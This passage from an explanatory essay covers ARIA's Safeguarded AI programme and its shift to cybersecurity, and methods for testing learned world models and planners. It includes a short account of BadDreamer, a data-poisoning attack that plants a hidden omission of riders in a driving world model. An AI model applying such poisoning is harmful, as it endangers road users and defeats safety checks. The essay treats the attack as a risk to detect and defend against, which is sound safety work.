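The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice has moved towards simpler environments. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by David Dalrymple, in 2024. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

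In November 2025 the agency cancelled its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. In the revised thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), the new director, Nora Ammann, confirms that £18 million moved from training AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. She adds that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

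ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally powerful system without one. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

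Cybersecurity is urgent because AI is getting better at attacks, and Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology. There is also a precedent in an American military research programme, where formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Proofs on that scale took too much human labour to become routine, but Ammann expects AI to change this.

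A verified firewall also needs a much simpler world model than a power grid does, because the proof can cover any message an attacker might send. But the firewall still runs on hardware and exchanges data with unverified software, and most of the bugs researchers found in earlier verified systems were in such exchanges. The call for proposals under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* accordingly asked for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

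The change means that the programme will produce less evidence on whether models of the physical world can be good enough. It is not evidence against guaranteed safe AI, because ARIA does not attribute it to a failed attempt by its researchers to build such models. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices for later, but the programme ends in 2027.

Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Outsiders will need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the actual system in front of them. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, so the models would still need to be validated.

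### Ranking robots in a learned simulator

Most world models that AI developers use today are learned from data, often video, and many would count as level 1. Developers use them to choose actions, to train robots on simulated experience, or to estimate how well a robot will perform before trying it. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers check whether such models are safe to rely on.

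Estimating a robot's performance inside a learned model could save many hours of real trials. WorldGym, for example, runs a robot's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) many times in such a model. Wang and colleagues list its main measure as ranking correlation, which shows whether policies that do better in the simulator also do better by the reference standard. They treat its value for deployment decisions as an open question.

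A simulator can rank policies correctly and still overestimate how often each one succeeds. Suppose five policies deliver a package successfully in 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of real trials, while the simulator predicts 85, 88, 91, 94 and 97%. The order is right and the correlation is 1, so a company could use the simulator to pick the best policy. But if the company accepts a failure rate of at most 5%, it would wrongly approve that policy, because the predicted failure rate is 3% and the real one is 10%.

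The company could use the real trials to correct the simulator, since every 3 points in the simulator correspond to 10 in reality. This would be calibration, so the company would need to test the correction on a sixth policy. It would also need many trials. If the best policy succeeds in 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%, which includes both the real 90% and the simulator's 97%.

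It is also not always clear what to compare a learned model with. Real trials are expensive and include few rare hazards. A conventional simulator can replay the same situation with different actions, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may leave out the same things as the model under test. Some researchers use another AI model to judge whether a simulated run was safe, but then they have to validate that model too.

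Realistic images are also a poor guide to a simulator's accuracy. A learned simulator may generate a convincing video of a robot moving down an aisle but put a shelf in the wrong place, or it may predict much the same future whatever the robot does. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the action and checking that the predicted future changes correctly. A recording of real events can't provide this test by itself, because it shows the outcome of only one course of action.

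### How planners exploit a model's mistakes

A planner is a program that compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. Even a model that is accurate on average can mislead a planner, because the action that looks best is often one whose result the model has overestimated.

Suppose the warehouse robot must pass people at a distance of at least 0.5 m. Its planner compares 100 routes, all of which really come within 0.3 m of someone. The model's predictions are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. For a route picked at random, the model would wrongly predict a safe distance only 2.3% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 100 routes looks safe is

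1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The planner will choose such a route if it finds one. The route that looks best has a predicted distance of about 0.55 m on average, but its real distance is 0.3 m.

A more accurate model lowers the risk of a mistake, but a planner that compares more routes can cancel the gain. If the engineer halves the standard deviation to 0.05 m, the chance of a mistake among 100 routes falls to about 0.3%. A faster planner that compares 100,000 routes would bring it back up to about 96%. An ordinary validation test measures the error on typical routes, so it would show that the new model was twice as accurate in both cases.

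Real errors also cluster where the training data are thin. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that is faster, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the forklifts that drive there never appeared in its training data. The model could be excellent in the corridor, and the planner would still choose the shortcut, where the model is wrong.

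Wang and colleagues cite an experimental study which found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step, measured by likelihood, need not correlate with how well a controller performs when it uses the model. Other researchers have studied robots that learn from a fixed set of old data and so can't test a doubtful action. A method called MOPO lowers the predicted reward of an action where the model is uncertain, so the planner is less likely to choose it.

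The engineer could do something similar by requiring a larger predicted distance. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m and 100 routes, a requirement of 0.83 m instead of 0.5 m would keep the chance of accepting any unsafe route below about 5%. But this works only if she knows how large the errors are, and in the shortcut the model may be both wrong and confident. The paper on a later method, COMBO, reports cases in which the uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to guide the planner. Even estimates that are right on average may be wrong for the few plans that a planner selects.

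Delgrange proposes that the robot keep checking its model against the real environment as it learns, and that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data. The robot could also keep a set of models that all fit its data, and change its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every model. This would guard against exploiting a single model's mistake, provided at least one model in the set includes forklifts. Existing versions of the method need a lot of data and don't scale to large environments. Delgrange offers the combined system as a research agenda.

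Someone could also plant a mistake in the model for the planner to find. In an attack called BadDreamer, researchers added a rider to the opening frames of driving videos but left the rider out of the frames that followed. A model trained on these videos learned to leave a rider out of its forecast even when the rider was in plain view. A test on ordinary videos could easily miss this error because it is tied to one kind of scene.

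### Testing the decision as well as the prediction

Wang and colleagues recommend testing the model and the planner together. Starting from one situation, evaluators take a fixed set of candidate plans and assess each in the learned model and in an independent reference, such as a controlled test site. They then calculate the selection regret

U_ref(τ*) − U_ref(τ̂)

where U_ref is a plan's value according to the reference, τ* is the best plan that meets the constraints, and τ̂ is the plan the learned model would choose. If the best route really scores 10 and the chosen one scores 7, the regret is 3, however accurate the model was on the other routes. Evaluators should also count the unsafe plans that the model labelled safe.

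No standard test of this kind exists yet. A fixed set of plans would miss the effect of a longer search, so evaluators should include plans that the planner found after searching as long as it will in use. If the planner never generates a safe plan, ranking the others perfectly won't help.

The review draws on 163 works, found by a search that ran to September 2026, and is not meant to be exhaustive. Studies of models often report prediction errors without showing which error changed a decision. Studies of robots record collisions but not what the model had predicted, so it is unclear whether the model, the planner or the brakes were at fault. None of the evaluation methods that Wang and colleagues examined measures the whole chain from the model's internal state to physical harm and timely intervention. In one experiment with a real quadcopter, a learned model detected unexpected forces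 by comparing its predictions with what happened, but this doesn't show that the aircraft could have recovered.

Evidence is scarcest on the effects of updating a world model. New training data can improve the model's forecasts for one route and worsen them for another. It can also change which routes the planner prefers, even if the planner itself is unchanged. A proof about the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers keep a fixed set of old test situations, add each newly discovered hazard to the tests, and compare the old and new versions before release.
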